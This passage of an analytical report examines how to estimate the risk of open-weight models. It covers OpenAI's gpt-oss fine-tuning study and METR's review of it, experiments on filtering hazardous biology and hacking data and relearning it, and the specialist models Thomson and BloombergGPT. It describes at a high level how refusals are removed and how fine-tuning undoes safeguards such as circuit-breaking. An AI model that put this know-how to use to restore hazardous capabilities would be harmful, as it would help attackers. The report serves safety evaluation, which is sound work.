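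That inference is weak for private data. It rests on a comparison of two models that may differ in many other ways. The direct test would have been to give gpt-oss the missing documents and measure it again. Halving the amount of text on a subject may also have little effect on what a model learns if the remaining half covers the same facts. A company's unpublished results, however, may appear nowhere in the pretraining data, so the model may never have learned them.

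The researchers point out that assembling some of their data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The result is therefore a reasonable upper estimate for novices, but not for a drug company or a military laboratory with much better data.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's published account of the review is useful partly because it explains the review's limits.

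METR's review had a narrow scope. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that improved the elicitation or added tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be implemented within 14 business days using obtainable data. A proposal to find out what several years of laboratory records would add could hardly have met the last condition. METR also didn't judge the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR started with a draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI had first tried the method.

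METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its account before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request because the passage referred to differences between the published study and a confidential draft. The passage concerned OpenAI's criteria for the High threshold, which METR remained least satisfied with.

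The review did improve the study. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One was to train on data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, and OpenAI responded with the set of deliberately flawed protocols. Another led OpenAI to rerun every model on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because the earlier version had overstated performance. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted. METR's table shows eight, and the difference may be one that METR considers only partly addressed. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. It rejected a recommendation to give the model several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little benefit from extending it to the rest.

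OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. It replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. ProtocolQA seemed especially important to METR because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. If that test was decisive, the tuned gpt-oss was about 26 points short of High, and private data would have had to improve its score a great deal to close the gap. If the decision rested on a mixture of evidence, the gap could have been much smaller, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate it.

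OpenAI's later decisions make this harder to judge. It treated GPT-6 Astra as High even though that model also scored below the High threshold on published protocols. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating o3 differently, but readers can't check them against a published rule. Ryan Greenblatt, whose password experiments tested the same kind of elicitation, was mostly satisfied with OpenAI's biology evaluations. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Greenblatt still saw about a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would look High in hindsight.

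### The start-up outside the threat model

According to a footnote in METR's account, OpenAI's threat model would not have covered a biology start-up that extensively retrained gpt-oss and then published the new weights. METR says OpenAI didn't ask it to consider what might happen if someone with more resources than the assumed attacker made the model more capable, whether on purpose or by accident.

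The omission matters because, in the start-up's case, one party improves the model and another misuses it. OpenAI's attacker has to gather the data, pay for the computing, train the model and cause the harm alone. The start-up is a legitimate company that does the expensive part for ordinary commercial reasons, and it may have years of experimental results, a staff of biologists and a budget well above seven figures. The attacker then only needs to download the finished model and remove any refusals, which is the easiest part of the process.

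The company's good intentions offer little protection. Many biological skills are useful for both medicine and weapons, so a start-up that teaches a model to rescue failed virus experiments may help an attacker even if nothing in its training data looks like weapons data. The start-up can also keep its records private and still pass on much of what the model learned from them by publishing the weights.

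The case may be unlikely, because a start-up whose main asset is its data has a strong motive to keep the resulting model private and could test it before publishing it. But some organisations publish models to attract customers or support research, and the weights could also be stolen. A start-up would also need to recognise that its model had become dangerous, and it would probably have less experience of such testing than OpenAI. OpenAI's result therefore applies to gpt-oss and the versions an attacker with a few million dollars could make from it, but not to everything that other organisations might later build on gpt-oss and release.

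### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI asked whether the tuned model was dangerous enough in itself to reach High (absolute risk) and how much risk releasing gpt-oss would add to that already posed by existing models (marginal risk). On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers therefore concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public but would not substantially advance them.

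This conclusion is stronger in one respect because OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous but tested its rivals as released, using only prompts to get around refusals. A rival that matches the tuned gpt-oss without such tuning would probably do better with it. But the comparison is less reassuring on unpublished protocols, where both the released and the tuned gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models. According to Papernotes, the tuned version scored 25.7%, compared with 18.4% for the best other open model. Mowshowitz also thought one of OpenAI's charts showed a potentially substantial jump.

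Models with equal scores can also differ in how easily people can customise them. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and the Qwen model about 235 billion. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion, uses only about five billion of them for each token, and runs on a single 80 GB GPU. A small laboratory that could never fine-tune Kimi K2 might be able to train gpt-oss on its own records. The researchers list ease of fine-tuning among the factors their scores don't measure.

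A model's marginal risk can change within weeks. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI judged them competitive with the fine-tuned model. These stronger models from other companies lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, although it was as dangerous as before.

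Repeated often enough, this reasoning could justify almost any level of danger. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on some test, experts consider 60 dangerous, and every developer allows itself to beat the existing best by two points. Five releases later, the best open model scores 60, and no developer has broken the rule. Mowshowitz describes the same gradual escalation and notes that the rule depends on what counts as a "substantial" advance. He still finds the rule reasonable, arguing that matching a danger someone else has already created doesn't add much to it. OpenAI's researchers warn of the problem themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well. An absolute limit prevents this escalation only if the developer applies it to the strongest version that others could make, and private data, among other things, could make a version stronger than the one tested.

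### The yardsticks since 2025

The models in this comparison are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI's researchers expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. By March 2026, Casper and colleagues cited estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to twelve months, and o3 dates from April 2025. The leading open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data, but it still scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. OpenAI used a different test, but a developer can no longer argue that a new open model is acceptable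 because it performs no better than o3.

The small effect of specialist training may also be out of date. Cybersecurity data did little for gpt-oss because the model was a poor agent, and today's models are much better agents. Donoway and colleagues found that training on the same task could switch from teaching a new skill to drawing out an existing one once a model had learned the underlying skills. There is also some evidence that larger models have more hidden capability to draw out. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards. The difference in dangerous biological, chemical and cyber capabilities grew with model size. Removing safeguards is different from adding private data, but the result is another reason not to assume that a stronger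 open model would gain as little from fine-tuning as gpt-oss did.

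## Hazardous data left out of training and added back later

OpenAI filtered biology text out of gpt-oss's pretraining data but never trained the model on the missing documents to see what they would restore. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, pretraining language models with and without text related to biological threats, then fine-tuning the filtered models on such text and measuring how much they learned. Because they controlled what each model was trained on, they knew that the filtered models lacked data rather than having an ability that was merely hidden.

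### How the filter worked

The team, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, worked with facts that are related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves. To build the filter, they had a language model list keywords from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the keywords and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then checked the rest and rejected those too close to the subject. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

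The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in a main phase and 50 billion in a final phase, which had more instructional and specialist text. For one model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword list had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. For another, they used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they also removed many harmless documents.

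To check that the knowledge was really missing, the team needed questions that a model couldn't reliably answer without it. On WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side and is scored on the probability it assigns to each one. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

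### What 305 million tokens restored

To add the knowledge back, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents in two passes, totaling 305 million tokens and roughly 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). They repeated the attack four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with adapters. The filtered models withstood it far better than models whose safeguards had been added after pretraining. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo such safeguards.

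In a statement published by the University of Oxford, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." The paper is more cautious and says that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. The team stopped there because it had been through its documents twice, not because the filtering was found to fail at that point. The 305 million tokens were also only about 1/1,800 of the models' pretraining data, and a laboratory with a bigger archive could train for longer.

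The team also fine-tuned the models on general text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit-broken models, which had been trained on the hazardous material and then trained to suppress it, quickly recovered the suppressed knowledge. The filtered models' scores didn't change. A bank that fine-tunes a circuit-broken model on loan files might therefore accidentally restore the model's knowledge of biological threats, and an evaluator could check for this by fine-tuning the model on almost any text. If the model never had the knowledge, the evaluator needs to fine-tune it on data about that subject or a closely related one.

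The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a document with the answer, as in the retrieval experiment described earlier. Circuit-breaking blocked this, but no model resisted the combination of fine-tuning and a supplied document. A deployer creates the same combination when, for ordinary reasons, it fine-tunes a model on its own records and connects it to its document store.

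O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it directly, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring for private records, because an outsider who copies a model fine-tuned on them gets some of their contents without finding the records themselves.

One failed experiment shows that a higher score is easy to misread. The team had a model rewrite the documents with incorrect biology, then added the false versions to the training data, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The team suspects that these documents made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at guessing. A deployer's records could raise a score in the same way. An evaluator could estimate this part of the gain by training a second copy of the model on false or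 irrelevant biology text and comparing the two copies' scores.

### Cheap computing and expensive data

Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. If a chip rents for $3 to $6 an hour, that costs about $100 to $200, and a few hundred dollars would also cover a failed attempt. But the filter largely withstood these attacks. Undoing it would cost more, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

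The estimate also applies only to a small model. Computing per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same run on a model with 70 billion parameters would cost perhaps $1,000 to $2,000. The number of tokens the larger model would need is harder to predict. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, among filtered models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, the larger ones needed less fine-tuning to catch up with unfiltered models, measured as a share of the computing used in pretraining. The absolute amount can still rise, since a model that takes 100 times as much computing to pretrain and needs half the share would need 50 times as much computing to catch up.

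The advantage of filtering over other safeguards varies too. The same experiments compared filtering with unlearning, which is further training intended to erase knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the unwanted documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover the knowledge as a model that had undergone unlearning, and a model trained without the individual unwanted tokens needed 13 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a gap of more than ten times by removing whole documents, although they used different safeguards and a different test. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a "filtered" model has any particular level of resistance to relearning.

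Developers may be able to raise that level. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with extra updates during pretraining that push the model away from the unwanted subject. In experiments that used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, the combination made the subject harder to teach back than filtering alone did. Difficulty was measured by how many tokens of medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model could. An evaluator can compare that number with the size of a real archive, which makes it more informative than a pass or fail after a fixed number of steps. However, the largest model had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones might have enough capacity to learn the subject despite the suppression.

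O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to find good data harder to get than computing power. WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. O'Brien's team thinks that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take much expert time, and that truly hazardous data would be even harder to collect. Attackers may have cheaper substitutes. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* reports that training open models on harmless answers from a stronger model recovered about 40% of a capability gap in hazardous chemistry.

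A company that already holds the relevant records doesn't need to obtain the data that was left out of training. If a filtered model is protected by the difficulty of getting that data, the protection is weakest against companies with the most relevant private data.

### Genome models trained without certain viruses

Some biological models are trained on genetic sequences instead of text. Evo 2, for example, predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next token. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, out of the training data, and the model performed poorly on them. Wei, Che and colleagues tested whether this poor performance persists after fine-tuning in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). They used the seven-billion-parameter version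 of Evo 2 and examined three abilities: predicting the sequences of viruses that infect humans, ranking mutations by their measured effects, and predicting how virulent a strain is.

For the sequence test, they held out one group of viruses, fine-tuned the model on related groups and tested it on the held-out group. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the real sequence a higher probability. When they held out a single species and trained on others from the same genus, perplexity fell within 50 steps to the level of harmless sequences from the model's original training data. This took less than one chip-hour. When they held out a whole genus, learning was much slower. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity by about 20%, but it was still higher than for the harmless sequences. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

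Before fine-tuning, the model showed almost no ability to rank mutations. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.034 with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About 29 chip-hours of fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.164, close to that of ESM 2, a protein model trained without such a filter.

Wei and colleagues then tried a linear probe, which uses labelled examples to fit a simple formula to the model's internal activations without changing its weights. On a slightly different selection of mutations, the probe reached 0.159 without fine-tuning. On virulence, the best probe reached a correlation of 0.46, and fine-tuning improved that by only about 5%.

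A good part of what fine-tuning seemed to restore was therefore already in the model. Evo 2's low score on mutations had earlier served as evidence that it had learned little about these viruses. The probe suggests that it had learned something relevant from the rest of its training data, but that its ordinary predictions didn't reveal this. An evaluator who tested a filtered model only through its normal outputs could mistake a latent capability for a missing one, then conclude that a deployer's data had supplied it.

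None of these scores is high. A correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings, and ESM 2 is a weak standard to match. Wei and colleagues say their results don't show that Evo 2 poses a real-world threat. The virulence data has only 369 records, all from one type of virus. Closely related strains could appear in both the training and test data, so the probe may partly be recognising that strains are related. The same probing method did clearly worse on a language model that had never been trained on genomes, which suggests that Evo 2 contributes something, but it's unclear how much of that contribution is knowledge of virulence.

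Fine-tuning on relevant sequences also affected the tests unequally, sharply reducing perplexity within 100 steps but barely changing how well the model predicted virulence. A developer who used perplexity as an easier substitute for the other tests would have seen a large recovery even though the ability of interest had hardly changed.

These results are compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, though they look more pessimistic about filtering. Evo 2 recovered quickly when the added data closely resembled the test, but slowly when the data was only distantly related to it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues had removed almost everything that mentioned their subject, including much of the surrounding literature, so their models had less to build on. This fits Donoway and colleagues' finding that the effect of new data depends on what the model has already learned.

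### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Both experiments used small models by the standards of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger, with about three trillion parameters. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training expanded. The company traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data (used between pretraining and fine-tuning) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, it removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It published results with and without the removed data.

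This exclusion was narrower than those in the biology experiments. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it had probably already been trained on a good deal of text about software flaws.

Moonshot tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

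Removing the security data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But with that data included, the new training would have raised K3's score by 57.2 points. Removing it took away only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, so most of the improvement must have come from the rest of the training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking may be hard to filter for a similar reason, since much of it is ordinary programming skill and persistence.

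Maier does not report testing how much capability fine-tuning on the removed data would restore. The 90.5% score is a rough reference point because it comes from a similar model trained with that data. Someone who rebuilt the dataset and fine-tuned on it might recover some or all of the 9.5 points, though data added at the end of training may not work as well as data mixed in throughout. Fine-tuning could also raise the score above 90.5%, since a security company's private records could add techniques that Moonshot's data lacked.

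The released model is very capable at hacking even without fine-tuning. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model released in June, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot didn't want its open weights to extend, in the company's words, "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard is relative to other models, so a model can meet it and still give a deployer with private security data a very strong starting point.

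### When only one organisation holds the data

General models are trained without private data, just as O'Brien's filtered models were trained without the removed documents. But a model that lacks a drug company's unpublished experiments has still been trained on textbooks, published papers and perhaps the company's own patents. The private records may therefore be more like Evo 2's missing species than its missing genus, in which case a fairly small archive of them could improve the model quickly.

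A model can generalise from a few records if they mostly fill in details of a pattern it already knows. If the records are valuable because they contradict the published literature, the model may have to learn them almost one by one. For example, it can't infer from related facts that a standard procedure always fails with a certain cell line. For records like that, retrieval may be more useful to the deployer than fine-tuning.

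A more basic problem is that evaluators may not have the missing data. O'Brien and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Moonshot all had it, so they could add it back or compare the model with one trained on it. An evaluator without a company's records can do neither. The company could run the comparison itself and report the scores without handing over the documents, but the evaluator would have to trust the company to choose suitable tests and try hard enough.

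An evaluator could also use a published subject as a stand-in for private data, training one model without it and then adding the documents back in stages of, say, one million, ten million and 100 million tokens. If the model regained a tenth of the missing performance after one million tokens and half after ten million, a deployer with ten million tokens of similar records would be a serious concern, even though the evaluator had never seen those records. Repeating the experiment with subjects more and less similar to the rest of the training data would show how much that similarity matters.

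The estimate would be rough. Published papers are tidier than laboratory notebooks and leave out most failures, so a model may learn different amounts from a token of each. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relationship between the effort spent building a hazardous dataset and its effect in fine-tuning is not well understood. The experiment is also expensive, because it requires pretraining a separate model for each excluded subject. Moonshot avoided much of that cost by changing only the later stages of training, but its released model may have retained much of what it had already learned about the subject.

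### Restricting access to the data

If data is harder to obtain than computing power, controlling the most hazardous data may do more good than trying to make every model resist fine-tuning. Researchers already do this on a small scale. People must apply for access to the WMDP biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues used. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld the documents that their filter had removed. A good filter gathers the hazardous material in one place, so publishing what it removed would save an attacker the work of finding it.

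O'Brien and colleagues also propose combining filtering with controlled access. A company could train a closed model without the hazardous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and connect the two only for trusted users. This relies on filtered models' ability to use information in their prompts. A vaccine researcher could get detailed answers, while someone without database access would get little hazardous information from the same model. The company could also withdraw access later. With an open-weight model, the arrangement protects only the database, because anyone who gets the documents elsewhere can supply them to the model.

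Restrictions work best on data that is new, unpublished and expensive to reproduce, and they come too late for much other data. Wei and colleagues used only public datasets, and nobody can recall the existing copies. Their species test also suggests that restricting a single dangerous item would achieve little if its close relatives remained available. An effective restriction would have to cover whole groups of related data, including material that researchers need for vaccines and treatments.

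Private owners may already guard their unpublished data closely, so a rule about who can read it might change little. The rule would also need to cover models trained on the data. Otherwise, the biology start-up in METR's example could comply and still publish its model.

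## Specialist models in law, medicine and finance

METR's biology start-up is hypothetical, but Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax research services, has already done something similar. In August 2026, it launched Thomson, a language model built by training an open-weight model on the company's private archive. It also published the weights of a smaller version. The company tested the original model, an intermediate version and the finished one, so readers can see roughly which stages of training produced the gains. Two older cases, in finance and medicine, are less favourable to specialist training.

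### How Thomson Reuters built Thomson

The larger version of Thomson started as Qwen3.5-397B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the smaller one as Qwen3.6-35B. The launch announcement mentioned only an open-source foundation. *Thomson Reuters built its own AI model on Alibaba's Qwen* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief technology officer, Joel Hron, named Qwen in an interview. The private material came from the legal services Westlaw and Practical Law, the tax service Checkpoint, and the Reuters news archive. Thomson Reuters says it has used less than 10% of this content so far.

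Chen, Parker and colleagues describe three phases of training in *Thomson*, the company's technical report. In the first, they worked with Imperial College London to change the values the model had inherited from Alibaba, especially on politically contested subjects. They weakened an activation pattern associated with unwanted answers, then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training the resulting model, Snowdon, took about 210 chip-hours and didn't use the company's archive.

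The second phase was continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens. Roughly a third were private documents, a third were rewritten versions of those documents, and a third were general text to limit forgetting. In one rewrite, a dense court opinion about prison transfers became a lesson that set out the legal questions, the court's reasoning, and practice questions with answers. The private documents came to about 67 billion tokens, more than 200 times the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore missing biology knowledge, though Thomson is also a much larger model.

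Continued pretraining damaged skills that Qwen already had. To restore them, the team merged the new weights with the old ones:

W = (1 − α) W_before + α W_after

If α is 0.3, the merged model keeps 30% of the change in each weight. The team also tried gentler methods, including low-rank adapters, lower learning rates and shorter training. These reduced the damage but weakened the legal gains by a similar amount. After the third phase, none of the models trained this way beat a model that had skipped continued pretraining. Aggressive training followed by a merge that kept only a small part of the change produced a model that beat it on both legal and general tests. An evaluator who used a small adapter to estimate the value of this archive could therefore have concluded that it was worth nothing.

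Chen and colleagues report this comparison in standardised units, so it doesn't translate into points on a legal test. A third of the added text was general, so the private documents may not account for all of the gain. Encouragingly for evaluators, the team worked out how to select and rewrite documents by experimenting on small models, using public text in place of the private archive.

In the third phase, the model learned to favour the better of two answers and then went through reinforcement learning. The archive supplied answer keys. A model read a private document and wrote a question that the document answered. Thomson then tried to answer without seeing the document, while a second model that could see it gave hints or judged the result. The company also had hundreds of specialists to help set training goals, write examples and compare answers. Finally, the model practised long research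 tasks with the company's own search tools.

Gillin (2026), in *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work*, puts the cost of the project at about $40 million over two years, including staff and computing. The final training run for the larger model took three weeks and cost about $450,000, roughly 1% of the total. The run used 4.6 × 10²³ operations, far below the 10²⁵ threshold for the EU's stricter rules.

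OpenAI's assumed attacker, with a seven-figure computing budget, could afford the final run but not the whole $40 million project. A second company could repeat the work for less, because Chen and colleagues have published much of the method and most of the money went on research and infrastructure. It would still need its own archive and experts.

### Where the gains over Qwen came from

The table gives some of the company's own results for the larger model, as percentages. LegalBench is a public collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks. In the deep research tests, a model searches the company's databases and writes a long report with citations. Harvey, a legal AI company, created a benchmark that tests models as agents on legal work.

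| Test | Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 78.8 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Other legal reasoning | 66.5 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| Legal summaries | 82.5 | 87.9 | 90.0 |
| Legal deep research | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 |
| Harvey's agent benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Average of ten legal categories | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Tax questions | 85.1 | 88.2 | 87.9 |
| Tax deep research | 78.7 | 70.4 | 82.4 |
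| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

Thomson gained about five points on the legal average, but the Snowdon column shows that not all of the gain came from the private archive. On LegalBench and the tax questions, the whole gain appeared before the model had seen any of the archive. The seven legal categories other than document processing, deep research and Harvey's benchmark average 71.5 for Qwen, 74.5 for Snowdon and 75.7 for Thomson, so about 70% of the improvement in those categories came before the model saw the private text.

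The model probably didn't learn much law from 210 chip-hours of training for political neutrality. The training more likely drew out latent capability by changing how the model answered. Scores on ContractScrub, a test of finding drafting errors in contracts, fit this explanation. Qwen scored 40.9, Snowdon 55.4 and Thomson 56.3.

The team found another way to raise Qwen's scores without private data. In a method called Fusion, a model writes three answers and then combines them into a final one. On four groups of tests (legal reasoning, factual accuracy, lawyers' queries and ContractScrub), Qwen averaged 65.1 with a single attempt and 71.2 with Fusion. Thomson averaged 71.9 with a single attempt. By the formula for the share of a gap recovered, Fusion gave Qwen

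(71.2 − 65.1) / (71.9 − 65.1) = 90%

of the gain from training. This flatters Fusion somewhat, because Thomson can use it too. Thomson then reaches 73.9, and Qwen's share falls to 69%. Even so, an evaluator who had only the public weights and was willing to pay about four times as much per answer could have found most of the gap on these tests.

On Harvey's benchmark, by contrast, Snowdon did much worse than Qwen, but Thomson then gained 29 points over Snowdon and finished 15 above Qwen. Fusion's four groups of tests don't cover this kind of work. Much of the gain probably came from the third phase, in which the model practised using tools over many steps, but the published scores don't separate the effects of the phases.

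Chen and colleagues also report that Thomson's average across 24 categories rose from 73.0 to 78.5. More than half of that rise comes from two categories that are weak evidence about the effect of private legal data. Political neutrality, which rose by 46 points, isn't a capability. The score for handling long documents rose from 53.0 to 75.3, but Snowdon had already reached 74.6. The much smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 73.8, so the larger Qwen's low score looks more like a problem with the test set-up than a weakness in the model.

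The smaller Thomson gained less. According to the technical report's text, the model's average on seven public legal benchmarks rose from 54.6 to 63.5. But the original Qwen model's scores in the accompanying table average 61.1, which makes the gain just over two points instead of 8.9.

### Company tests and outside tests

Outside researchers wrote several of these benchmarks, including LegalBench, but Thomson Reuters ran them. It also wrote 20 internal benchmarks with its own experts. No model can have memorised private questions from the web. But a company that trains a model and writes its tests may favour the same kinds of answer in both, even if it keeps the test questions out of the training data.

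The company's overall average placed Thomson between two leading models from the first half of 2026, one point below Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and half a point above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thomson's lead over Opus on PRBench Legal Hard, a set of difficult professional questions, nearly disappeared between the launch and the technical report. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) gives the launch scores as 35.2% for Thomson and 31.5% for Opus. The technical report gives Thomson 31.6% and Opus the same 31.5%.

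Thomson Reuters also asked 35 attorney editors to compare Thomson's answers with those of five OpenAI and Anthropic models, without knowing which system had written them. On legal questions, they preferred Thomson's answer in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the rival model, and the rival's in 26% to 33%. They rated the answers about equally for legal soundness. Thomson's advantage was mainly in completeness, where it led by five to ten points.

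The study compared whole products. Thomson could search the company's legal databases, while its rivals could search only the web. When the team limited Thomson to news search, the editors preferred the full system on legal questions by 57% to 24%. But a variant labelled "model only" almost tied with the full system, at 40% to 41%. It's hard to see why a model with news search would do so much worse than one without it, unless the news results were a distraction or the two variants also had different instructions. The value of the databases therefore remains uncertain.

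Vals AI, an independent testing company, evaluated Thomson on three benchmarks. With one attempt per question, Thomson scored 73.4% on legal research, 44.0% on tax and 39.0% on the work of a junior financial analyst. These scores are more independent than Thomson Reuters' own, but Chen and colleagues list them beside Thomson's results with Fusion, not Qwen's results. A separate chart, which averages the legal research test with Harvey's benchmark, shows Thomson well ahead of Qwen. Evidence of what the training added still comes mostly from Thomson Reuters.

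Gillin noted at the launch that the results hadn't received extensive independent validation. Outsiders can check the smaller model because Thomson Reuters has published its weights as *Thomson-1.0-Small*. Its Qwen base is also public, so anyone with suitable hardware can test the two side by side.

### What Qwen's published scores could predict

A lawyer deciding whether to trust Thomson might have started with Alibaba's evaluations of Qwen, which Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B GGUF* reproduces. The table shows four of these scores beside those Thomson Reuters measured for Qwen and Thomson.

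| Test | Qwen, according to Alibaba | Qwen, according to Thomson Reuters | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 87.8 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 88.4 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28.7 | 24.8 | 28.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.6 | 91.4 | 89.9 |

Alibaba's scores for the original model would have predicted the general abilities of Thomson's model to within three points. Chen and colleagues present the rise on Humanity's Last Exam from 24.8 to 28.5 as an improvement, but this is doubtful because Alibaba had reported 28.7 for the original model. The two companies may have used different questions or settings, which can apparently affect scores as much as the training did.

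None of the four tests would have predicted the jump on Harvey's benchmark, and a legal exam wouldn't have helped much either. Qwen scored 86.8 and Thomson 90.8 on multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam, and Thomson showed no gain on a multiple-choice test drawn from law-school exams. Someone who tested Qwen's knowledge of law before release would have found little room for improvement. The gap was in carrying out long assignments, which an evaluator would have needed to test directly.

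*Alibaba's latest flagship models are open weights MoE performers* notes that Alibaba tested the models itself and disclosed little about how it built them. Readers therefore couldn't easily tell how much legal text Qwen had already been trained on, which would have been the most useful clue to how much further training on a legal archive could improve it.

### BloombergGPT and the arrival of GPT-4

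In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg tried a more expensive approach, training a model with 50 billion parameters from scratch on a mixture of general and financial text (Wu et al., *BloombergGPT*, 2023). *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) lists web pages, news, company filings, press releases and Bloomberg's own datasets among the financial sources. Bloomberg had collected this archive over decades and didn't release it, but much of the text had originally been public. Documents Bloomberg had written itself made up less than 1% of the training tokens.

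*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that BloombergGPT far outperformed the contemporary models it was tested against at judging the sentiment of financial text, and had a large lead on a task that combined finding names with linking them to the right company. The results were close on finding names alone, where BLOOM, a general model with 3.5 times as many parameters, came first. BloombergGPT was the best model of about its size on general tests, but it did worse than much larger ones.

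BloombergGPT's lead in finance didn't last. GPT-4 came out in the same month as the BloombergGPT paper. In a comparison by Xianzhi Li and colleagues later in 2023, GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT's published scores on most of the public financial tasks they shared. The main exception was identifying names in text. GPT-4 had no special access to Bloomberg's archive, so having a better general model mattered more on these tasks than having years of collected financial text.

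That comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It leaves out the tests most likely to favour Bloomberg, the company's 12 internal tasks, which outsiders couldn't run on GPT-4. It also can't show how much the archive helped, because the two models are very different. To find that out, Bloomberg would have had to train GPT-4 on the archive, which is closer to what Thomson Reuters later did with Qwen.

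### Medical models and their own bases

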